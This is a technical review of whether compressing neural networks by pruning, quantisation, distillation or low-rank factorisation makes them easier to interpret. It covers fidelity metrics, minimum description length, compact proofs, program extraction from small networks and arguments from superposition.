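# Model compression as a way to interpret neural networks

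## Interpreting a network through a smaller copy: the basic ideas

Model compression turns a trained neural network into a smaller one that behaves in much the same way. Engineers developed it to save memory and computing time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). According to *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), it needs at least 350 gigabytes of memory, and therefore at least five A100 graphics processors. Some researchers who study how networks work think the same techniques could also help people understand them. They reason that a small copy that still behaves like the large network may be easier to understand, and that what people learn from it may also hold for the large network. In this report, the *original* is the network that one wants to understand, and the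 *surrogate* is the simpler network that stands in for it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely. Someone who has only watched the network answer questions can also make predictions, but those depend on new questions resembling the old ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineer the network by breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does and how the parts interact, and then testing the guesses.

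Developers design the training procedure but don't specify the mechanisms a network learns, and training sometimes settles on solutions that no one expected. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers worked out only afterwards. A patient person can look at everything in a network of that size, but looking at GPT-3's weights at a rate of one per second, without sleep, would take about 5,500 years, and a single weight means almost nothing by itself. Automated tools help, but they also need more computation as networks grow, so studying a smaller network has obvious appeal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that training one such tool on a model with 9 billion weights can already take thousands of hours of processor time.

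### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. While it works, it keeps a long list of numbers for each position, which researchers call the residual stream. These numbers are activations: they change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. The network applies its layers one after another, and each layer adds something to the stream in two steps:

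h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves (the equations omit some rescaling). Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at the end equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers have added. Interpretability researchers rely on this heavily because it lets them split the final result into contributions from individual parts.

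The attention step consists of several attention heads side by side, which move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result into the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. One weight matrix turns the stream into inputs for a much larger set of neurons, each neuron applies a simple non-linear function to its input (in the earliest transformers, this function replaced negative values with zero), and a second matrix writes the neurons' outputs back to the stream. Each neuron therefore corresponds to one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, and both can be deleted with it.

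Neurons and attention heads make poor units of explanation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If a model represents the colour blue as a direction in its residual stream, the stream should point further in that direction when the text is about blue things, and artificially pushing the stream that way should make the model's output more about blue.

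To find such directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector h as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Dz

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and z records how strongly each one is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in z, so that only a few entries are active for any one token. People (or, increasingly, other language models) then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and describe what the entry represents. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as h has dimensions, so an SAE lengthens the list of parts in the hope that each part will be simpler. Barez and colleagues warn that accurate reconstruction does not show that the SAE has captured the original model's computation, because the SAE may produce the same activations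 in a different way.

A *circuit* is the set of parts and connections in a network that carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence, predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer transformer, an attention head in the first layer writes some information about the previous token into each position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to C and copy it into the prediction.

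Researchers check such claims by *ablation*: they switch off a part, or replace its output with an average, and see what changes. If the behaviour breaks down, the part was necessary. They can also ablate everything outside the proposed circuit to see whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. It rarely does so completely. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

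### Ways to shrink a network

Quantisation stores each weight as one of a small set of values. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. At 4 bits per weight, GPT-3's weights would fit in roughly 88 gigabytes. Quantisation keeps every neuron, head and connection, which suggests that a network can take up less memory without becoming easier to interpret.

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Pruning individual weights leaves the matrices the same size but with scattered zeros, and the share of weights that are zero is the network's *sparsity*. Pruning neurons reduces a layer's *width*. Engineers can also remove attention heads or entire layers, and removing layers reduces the network's *depth*. The residual stream makes removing a layer feasible, because the deleted layer's output is simply not added to the stream and the next layer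 still receives a vector of the right length.

Low-rank factorisation acts on one weight matrix at a time. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can read from and write to. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have a rank as high as 4,096. Replacing it with the product of a 4,096 × 512 matrix and a 512 × 4,096 matrix limits the rank to 512 and reduces the number of weights from 16.8 million to 4.2 million.

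Distillation trains a small network (the *student*) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the *teacher*), instead of cutting down the large network itself. The student can have a quite different architecture, and if it is trained only to match the teacher's outputs, its internal steps need not resemble the teacher's.

Most of these methods reduce performance, and *repair* is any adjustment or retraining that recovers it. Repair and distillation often overlap. For example, LLM-QAT, one of the methods in the survey by Zhu and colleagues, has the original generate text and then trains the quantised copy to match the original's output probabilities on that text. Anyone using a repaired copy to learn about the original should be more cautious than an engineer who only needs the performance, because a retrained copy may reach the same answer in a new way.

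### What a surrogate has to get right

To be useful for interpretation, a surrogate must produce outputs that closely match the original's on the same inputs (*behavioural fidelity*), and it must reach them by the same internal steps as the original (*mechanistic faithfulness*). It must also be easy for a person to work out what its parts do, as measured by a stated test (*readability*).

Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. An exact duplicate of the original scores perfectly on fidelity and faithfulness but is no easier to read. A rule such as "always answer B" is very easy to read but useless as a substitute for the original. A pruned copy might keep the circuit for repeated sequences while losing much of the original's information about geography.

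Researchers ought to worry most about a copy that produces the same outputs as the original but uses a different algorithm. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Either network may contain circuits that the other lacks, so an auditor who searched only the copy for signs of deception, and found none, would have learned little about the original.

There is evidence that compression causes this sort of damage. Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, reports that pruning can zero a circuit or invert it, and that a model with an inverted circuit may appear less damaged than one with a zeroed circuit when measured by perplexity, a standard score for language models. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) raises a similar concern that quantised copies may not preserve the SAE features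 researchers use to interpret the original model, even when they behave much like it.

Size is no substitute for a test of readability either. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a way to find shorter descriptions of networks, and even so concedes that a concise description is not necessarily easy for a person to interpret. Barez and colleagues suggest a test with people in it. Participants try to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, some with an explanation in hand and some without, and the value of the explanation is the difference in their accuracy:

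utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without)

### Measuring behavioural fidelity

Behavioural fidelity is the easiest of these properties to measure, and most compression studies measure little else. The most common measure is perplexity, for which lower scores are better. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens in a test text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

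Perplexity, however, does not compare the copy with the original. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) class it with accuracy as a capability metric, which measures how good a model is. They argue that compression calls for distance metrics, which measure how much the copy differs from the original. Suppose the original gives two tokens a probability of 0.25 each, while the copy gives one 0.5 and the other 0.125. Both models have a perplexity of exactly 4 on these tokens. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real models. The quantised models' log-probabilities for individual tokens looked like the original's with symmetric noise added, which leaves the average, and so the perplexity, unchanged. They call this a good analogy but do not claim that it accurately represents what compression does.

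The usual distance metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(v) is the probability that the original gives to token v, and Q(v) is the surrogate's, then at one position

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers let both networks read the same text and average the result over positions. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it weights each discrepancy by how likely the original considered the token.

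A cruder measure is agreement on the top answer, the share of positions or questions at which both networks rank the same option first. It doesn't always track KL divergence. For example, if the original network gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the copy gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in the original and 0.7 and 0.3 in the copy, the top answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.116, more than 100 times larger.

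Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined how KL divergence relates to changes in the top token across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. For one model on one body of text, the share of changed top tokens grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, because a small disturbance shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, whereas KL grows with the square of its size. The constant in this relation varies fourfold across models and texts, so KL figures from separate reports are risky to compare. Among pairs of compressed models from different settings whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 per cent, the model with the lower KL had changed more tokens in 11 per cent of cases. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between P(v) and Q(v),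 gave the wrong order in only 1 per cent.

For questions with a right answer, Dutta and colleagues introduced *flips*, the percentage of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. (Felicio uses the word more broadly, for any change of top token.) Suppose the original gets 70 of 100 questions right. In the copy, 5 of those right answers turn wrong and 5 of the wrong answers turn right. The copy's accuracy is still 70 per cent, but 10 answers have flipped. If 3 more questions went from one wrong answer to another, the flip rate would still be 10 per cent, but agreement on the top answer would fall from 90 to 87 per cent.

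Across six quantisation schemes and seven tasks, Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy changed by at most 2 per cent, even though as many as 13.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. They explain the near balance of gains and losses by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change, and one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2 per cent of them, against 5.0 per cent of the right ones. With four options, some of the changed wrong answers are still wrong, but a third or more become right, which is enough to make the gains and losses roughly equal.

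Dutta and colleagues grant that accuracy may be enough if the only aim is a good score on a similar test. It isn't enough for interpretation, because a surrogate that makes different mistakes from the original network cannot explain the original's mistakes.

A low flip rate applies only to the kind of input it was measured on. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared networks with proxies that use a more limited set of features. The proxies behaved much like the originals on familiar data but diverged from them on unfamiliar data, including programming languages the models had not seen. The proxy often did worse than the original on unfamiliar data, so a researcher relying on it would have underestimated how well the original generalises. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding is also hardest for a surrogate to meet on unfamiliar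 inputs.

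## The view that smaller networks are easier to understand

People who want to compress a network before interpreting it would shrink it until just before its outputs start to differ from the original's, then explain the smaller network. They give several reasons for expecting this to help, and one can accept some of them and reject others.

The most obvious reason to think smaller networks are easier to understand is that there is less to explain. If pruning cuts a layer from 1,000 neurons to 200, someone who describes neurons one at a time has a fifth as many to describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use "parsimony" to mean the number of things an explanation refers to, and they warn that this measure is slippery. It isn't always clear what counts as one thing, and a count treats complicated and simple things alike. In this example, pruning saves work only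 if describing a surviving neuron takes, on average, less than five times as long as describing an original one.

A second reason for this view is that trained networks contain many parts that do not affect their behaviour. If researchers can delete a neuron without changing the outputs, they can explain those outputs without mentioning it. This reasoning holds only if the test inputs cover all the behaviour that matters and the remaining parts still do what they did before.

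Researchers who look for circuits already use this reasoning for one behaviour at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from a network's output through the connections between the network's parts. At each connection, it substitutes the signal that the network produces on an altered prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the original network's output by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On other tasks, it tended to miss parts of the circuit that work against the right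 answer.

Automated analysis should also take less computation on smaller networks. ACDC reruns the network for every connection it tests. Each part of a transformer can read whatever earlier parts wrote to the residual stream, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Removing half the heads and MLPs would leave about a quarter of the connections, and each run would be quicker. Quantisation would not reduce the number of connections. Researchers would also lose much of the reduction in computation if they had to repeat the analysis on the original network to check the result.

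The remaining, more abstract argument is that a good explanation is a short description, so compressing something and explaining it are closely related tasks. The first researchers to prune networks to understand them had a similar idea.

### Pruning networks to find rules

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, proposed trimming a network in order to understand its behaviour "in terms of minimal 'rules'". Their method trains the network to a set level of performance, scores its input and hidden units (neurons) by relevance, removes the least relevant ones, and repeats the process. A unit's relevance is the difference it makes to the network's error:

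relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit

Removing every unit in turn to measure its relevance would be slow. As Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing*, Mozer and Smolensky instead attach a gate to each unit, with a value of 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it has no influence. They estimate the unit's relevance from the rate at which the error changes as the gate begins to close. The calculation that training already uses can supply this rate for all units at once.

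Mozer and Smolensky wanted to make networks easier to understand, and they also expected a network to learn better if it started with spare units and had them removed later, because the smaller network would have fewer ways to generalise wrongly.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, removed individual weights with a method they called Optimal Brain Surgeon. Once training has settled, a very small change to any weight has almost no effect on the error, so the damage from a larger change depends mainly on how sharply the error curves. The matrix H of second derivatives records this curvature. The estimated cost of deleting a weight w, after adjusting all the other weights to compensate, is

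cost = w² / (2 [H⁻¹]ww)

where [H⁻¹]ww is the diagonal entry for that weight in the inverse of H. A small weight can therefore be expensive to delete if the error is sensitive to it and the other weights cannot make up for its loss.

Hassibi and Stork compared their pruning method with two others on a network trained to compute "exclusive or" (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), and only theirs deleted the correct weights every time. On three small benchmark tasks, the MONK's problems, their method gave networks with 90, 76 and 62 per cent fewer weights than a standard training method that discourages large weights. NETtalk, a well-known system for pronouncing English text, used 18,000 weights. Hassibi and Stork pruned a network for the same task to 1,560 weights, and it generalised better. At one weight per second, a person could look through the smaller network in 26 minutes, compared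 with five hours for NETtalk.

These figures measure size and accuracy, but not whether anyone understood the pruned networks better. Hassibi and Stork listed understanding last among their reasons for pruning, after better generalisation, lower storage and faster training, and claimed only that pruning would "in some cases enable rule extraction".

Rule extraction means turning a trained network into if-then statements that a person can read. Researchers studied it a good deal in the 1990s, and some of the methods pruned the network first. Pruning helps because a neuron with fewer inputs has fewer combinations to check. For example, a neuron might receive ten yes-or-no inputs and switch on when their weighted sum passes a threshold. The inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, and the list of those that switch the neuron on may be very long. If pruning leaves only three inputs, there are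 eight combinations to check.

Other methods grouped similar weights together. Suppose the three surviving weights are 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and the threshold is 3. Replacing all three with 2 doesn't change when the neuron switches on, and it makes the inputs interchangeable, so the rule becomes "at least two of these three". This is close to quantisation, but here the weights share values to make the rule shorter. Both approaches work best when neurons behave like switches and their inputs already mean something to a person, such as "the patient has a fever".

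Three decades after skeletonization, Conmy and colleagues judged that progress towards interpretability through pruning had been limited. They said this in one sentence on related work and cited a single 2022 paper, so it is better read as the opinion of experienced researchers than as the result of a systematic review. They also distinguished ACDC from ordinary pruning. ACDC looks for the connections a network uses on a particular task, and it generally makes the network slower to run.

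### Explanations as short descriptions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. Someone who knows the rule for leap years, for example, does not need a list of them. Besides parsimony, they distinguish two measures of an explanation's simplicity. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

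The principle of minimum description length (MDL) uses the number of bits. It says that the best model of some data is the one that minimises

L(data) = L(model) + L(data, given the model)

The first term is the length of the model. The second is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data exactly, which amount to a list of the model's errors. A model that is too simple has a long list of errors, and one that is too elaborate adds more to the first term than it removes from the second.

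Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,024 different inputs, and a researcher wants to describe its answers. Listing them takes one bit each. The researcher can also state a rule and then list the exceptions, each of which takes 10 bits because 10 bits are enough to pick out one input from 1,024. (The table leaves out the few bits needed to say how many exceptions there are.)

| Description | Rule (bits) | Exceptions | Exceptions (bits) | Total (bits) |
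|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| List of all the answers | 0 | – | – | 1,024 |
| Short rule | 40 | 10 | 100 | 140 |
| Longer rule | 80 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Exact rule | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

MDL selects the longer rule, even though the short rule is easier to state and the exact rule makes no mistakes. Warrell and co-authors raised the same issue for networks, asking how much compression extracts the most information. In the table, the answer lies between the extremes. The answer is harder to find for a real network because someone first has to decide how to count the bits in an explanation.

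### Compressive refinement

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* applies minimum description length (MDL) to this problem. It treats the function the original network computes as the data and the explanation as the model. The first term then measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures how much correction the explanation needs.

A scientist with noisy measurements has to trade these terms off, since some of the errors may just be noise. Interpretability researchers can calculate exactly what the network does, so the paper proposes choosing a tolerance for error first and then looking for the simplest explanation within it. In the table, a tolerance of 1 per cent would select the 40-bit rule, and 0.5 per cent the 80-bit rule.

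How long an explanation is depends partly on who receives it, which makes the first term difficult to measure directly. The paper gets round this by proving an upper limit:

L(explanation) ≤ L(parts and wiring) + L(translation into human concepts)

Anyone who has a full description of the network's parts and wiring, and a method for translating the parts into human concepts, can work out the explanation without further information. The explanation therefore cannot need more bits than the description and the translation method combined. The description doesn't depend on the reader, so a computer can try to shorten it.

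*Compressive refinement* means rewriting a network as a different arrangement of parts that computes the same or nearly the same function, without lengthening the description of the parts and wiring. The paper illustrates this with a small classifier that uses 64 inputs to identify an animal and its colour. The description uses 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in a diagram of the network. Describing the classifier as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate animal and colour sections that both read from a shared intermediate stage takes 1,824. Cutting the colour section's link to the shared stage reduces this to 1,744, and a person can then explain how the classifier identifies colours without mentioning animals.

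Compression in this sense means shortening the description, which is different from removing parts. The second version of the diagram had 10 boxes and wires, up from 3 in the first, but its description was shorter because the boxes were much simpler.

The paper also proves that a refinement improves the upper limit when the bits saved on parts and wiring at least match any extra bits needed for translation. This always happens if the method of counting bits gives shorter descriptions to networks that people find easier to interpret. Whether any practical method does this has to be tested, and the paper reports no experiments. It does offer a reason for hope, a conjecture called explanatory optimism, which holds roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. If a network succeeds by exploiting regularities for which people already have concepts,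 removing everything else should leave something they recognise. The expectation that compression will help people in practice largely depends on this conjecture, though the theorems do not.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the link between short descriptions and understanding on very small transformers. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

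Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one network, then used summary statistics to confirm that the others worked the same way. The network's attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it.

They then used this knowledge to prove that the networks were accurate. Each proof consists of a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and an argument that the guarantee holds for any weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They devised 102 proof strategies, including a brute-force proof that runs the network on every input. The table gives three examples.

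| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Partial use of the interpretation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Fuller use of the interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box and leaves about a billion of these numbers. The second strategy separates the path that determines where the network attends from the path that copies, so it only has to check inputs containing at most three different numbers. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees 95 per cent accuracy. The third strategy also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number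 being attended to.

Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and conclude that short proofs seem to both require and provide understanding. They were less successful at keeping the guarantees tight, because wherever they replaced part of the network with a simplified account, they had to assume that whatever it left out did as much harm as possible.

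More faithful accounts of a network gave better guarantees of its accuracy. Some of the proofs treat the matrix that determines attention as if it had rank 1. This is nearly true, since the matrix's strongest direction is on average about 620 times as strong as the next. When a network's matrix was closer to rank 1, a proof of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness to rank 1 accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

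The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftover effects with no pattern anyone can describe. Suppose a calculation has 100 independent errors, each of 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. They will mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

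In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview with Filan, Gross described mechanistic interpretability as "compressing explanations of large models." Proof length measures how much compression a researcher has achieved. He said that checking every input took about a minute and a half for four numbers, but would take roughly as long as training GPT-4 for 20. He was also advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress useless noise, in the hope of making it easier to prove things about them. But some noise comes from circuits that matter elsewhere in the network, and researchers can't simply set that noise to zero.

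In their 2024 experiments, Gross and colleagues compressed explanations without changing the networks. The results support compressing a network first only if a smaller network also has a shorter explanation, which they did not test. They also used a toy task. They acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights and that they could not much shorten the part that deals with copying.

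### From small networks to code

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small networks from scratch and turned them into Python programs. Their work shows how readable a small network can be, but not whether a compressed copy of a larger network would reveal how the original works.

The MIPS system uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. For each task, MIPS searches an ordered list of about 75 million architectures for the smallest that gets every test example right. The researchers tried it on 62 tasks involving bits and whole numbers, after discarding any that their networks could not learn perfectly. Sixteen tasks needed a hidden state of only one number, and the largest hidden state had 81. Sometimes the size alone was informative. For example, a network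 that had to repeat the item from k steps earlier needed k + 1 numbers, one for each item it had to remember.

Even these minimal networks usually had weights that looked random. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, and a network's random starting point affects which set it learns. MIPS therefore rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates that make the weights as simple as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. It then checks whether the hidden states form clusters, which could represent bits, or lie on a regular grid, which could represent whole numbers. If it finds either pattern, it tabulates how each state leads to the next and searches for a simple formula that fits the table.

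In the network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the current output bit and the carry bit. The program that MIPS produced adds column by column and carries, much as people learn to do at school. MIPS found a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. It failed on tasks such as finding the most frequent number in a list, where the networks stored information in continuous quantities that do not fit into a table of separate states.

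Michaud and colleagues also ran MIPS without the rewriting step on a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list. The program it produced has five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates them with formulas whose purpose is hard to guess. With the rewriting step, the five variables hold the last five numbers, and the program adds them together.

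## The view that shrinking a network does not make it clearer

A sceptic can doubt that a smaller network has a shorter explanation, even while agreeing that short explanations are better than long ones. Compressing a network may make each of its parts perform more functions. A small network can also be as hard to interpret as a large one, and even a good explanation of the small network may be false of the original.

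### Crowding

A narrower copy has fewer dimensions in which to store features. If it keeps all the original's features, their directions have to overlap more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this kind of overlap in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes a list x of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and tries to restore the original list:

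h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises errors in x′, more heavily for features the researchers marked as important.

When the network had two dimensions for five features, which features it stored depended on how often they occurred. When all five were always present, it represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

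Rare features can usefully share a dimension because they seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. If each occurs independently on 5 per cent of inputs, they cancel out on only 0.25 per cent. A network that reserved the dimension for one feature would miss the other on 5 per cent of inputs.

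The overlap has a lower limit that depends on the width. Take m directions of length 1 in n dimensions, with m greater than n. The overlap of two directions is their dot product, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Averaged over all pairs,

mean squared overlap ≥ (m − n) / (n(m − 1))

The limit follows from the m × m matrix of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along certain axes) add up to m. At most n of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in n dimensions. The squared entries have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and that sum is smallest, at m²/n, when n eigenvalues equal m/n each. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) other entries gives the limit.

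The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 features. The last column shows the typical error in reading one feature when 20 others are present at strength 1, if their overlaps with it are as likely to be positive as negative.

| Dimensions | Mean squared overlap | Typical overlap | Typical angle | Typical error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 88° | 0.14 |
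| 100 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 85° | 0.42 |

Even in 100 dimensions, any two features are nearly at right angles. But the small overlaps add up, and an error of 0.42 is large when the feature has a strength of 1. A researcher examining the narrower network would often struggle to tell a weak feature from interference.

Experiments with toy models also suggest that extra width helps. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that wider models had more neurons that each responded to a single feature. Once the neurons outnumbered the features, adding more did little for performance and mostly produced more of these single-feature neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. If they are right, the network that is easiest to read is larger than the original, whereas compression produces a smaller one. They add that it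 is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. Shi and colleagues, however, describe models in which several features settled on the same neuron because of the random starting weights, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The main reply to the crowding argument is that a surrogate can drop features instead of representing them all. Shi and colleagues summarise a toy model in which the most important features get their own dimensions, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important are not represented. If a surrogate only has to reproduce one narrow behaviour, features that the behaviour doesn't use have no importance. Suppose the behaviour uses 200 of the 1,000 features, and only 4 others are present at a time instead of 20. The typical error in 100 dimensions is then 0.14, the same as for all 1,000 features in 500 dimensions.

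Networks can drop features even when all of them matter equally. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were present in each input. Narrow models represented some features with vectors of substantial length and the rest with vectors of almost zero length. Storing a feature creates interference, which gets worse as the model gets narrower, but the loss from ignoring a feature doesn't depend on width. Below a certain width, the model therefore achieves a lower loss by ignoring some features. Dropping features reduces the crowding but doesn't eliminate it, since even the narrowest models stored more features than they had dimensions.

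Some evidence suggests that language models behave similarly. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which narrow students distilled from a language model could improve only up to a point because they had discarded features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that distilled students relied on fewer interactions (joint effects of several parts of the input) than students trained without a teacher. The distilled students also shared more of their strongest interactions with the teacher.

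Someone using the surrogate would want to know which features it had dropped. The toy models of Guo and colleagues drop rarer features first, which would be a problem for an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found the opposite when they removed individual weights from language models. They trained one SAE on the original model and another on the pruned copy, then looked for matching features. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 30 per cent of the weights removed, 96 per cent of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 57 per cent of the most common fifth.

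This finding needs some caution, because SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points matched on fewer than 4 per cent of their entries. If the SAEs for the original and the copy shared a starting point, some of their matches may come from that starting point. This would affect rare features most, since training adjusts them least often.

### A smaller black box

Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* compares the simple models used to explain machine learning systems with scientists' toy models, such as the standard predator-prey equations. His *toy surrogate models* include short lists of rules and small decision trees. A doctor can follow a tree that predicts diabetes from a patient's age and weight, even if the system it imitates is too complicated to follow. These models work only if their inputs mean something to the person using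 them.

Compressed neural networks often remain opaque. Páez mentions that researchers compressed a deep network into a shallow one, and remarks that the result "is still a black box". He makes the point in a footnote and doesn't argue for it, but the definition of opacity he uses elsewhere suggests a reason. A process is opaque if nobody can break it down into steps that each make sense. Removing layers leaves fewer steps, but the remaining ones still multiply and add unlabeled numbers. Similarly, a transformer whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 has simpler weights, but nobody can tell from a list of them what its neurons do. Even the minimal networks that Michaud and colleagues trained were hard to read until MIPS rewrote them.

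Size still matters, since even a decision tree can grow too large to follow. Páez thinks only user studies can show at what size this happens.

A short explanation may also need a wider representation than the network itself uses. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, make this case by imagining that a researcher has to send a network's activations to a friend in as few bits as possible. GPT-2 Small has 768 activations at each position in a layer. At 7 bits each, sending them directly takes 5,376 bits per token. The researcher could instead send the friend an SAE's dictionary once, and then send only the active entries for each token. If A entries are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the length is at most about

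A × (B + log₂ D)

because each active entry needs a strength and a label saying which entry it is. One published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, about 65 of which are active for any token. The formula gives 1,405 bits, roughly a quarter of the direct method, although the SAE's representation is more than 30 times as wide.

The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because the SAE's reconstruction captures only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations. The comparison also leaves out the dictionary, which contains 19.2 million numbers. If each number takes 7 bits, the saving would offset the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. That is a short text for a computer, but a person would still have to interpret 25,000 dictionary entries.

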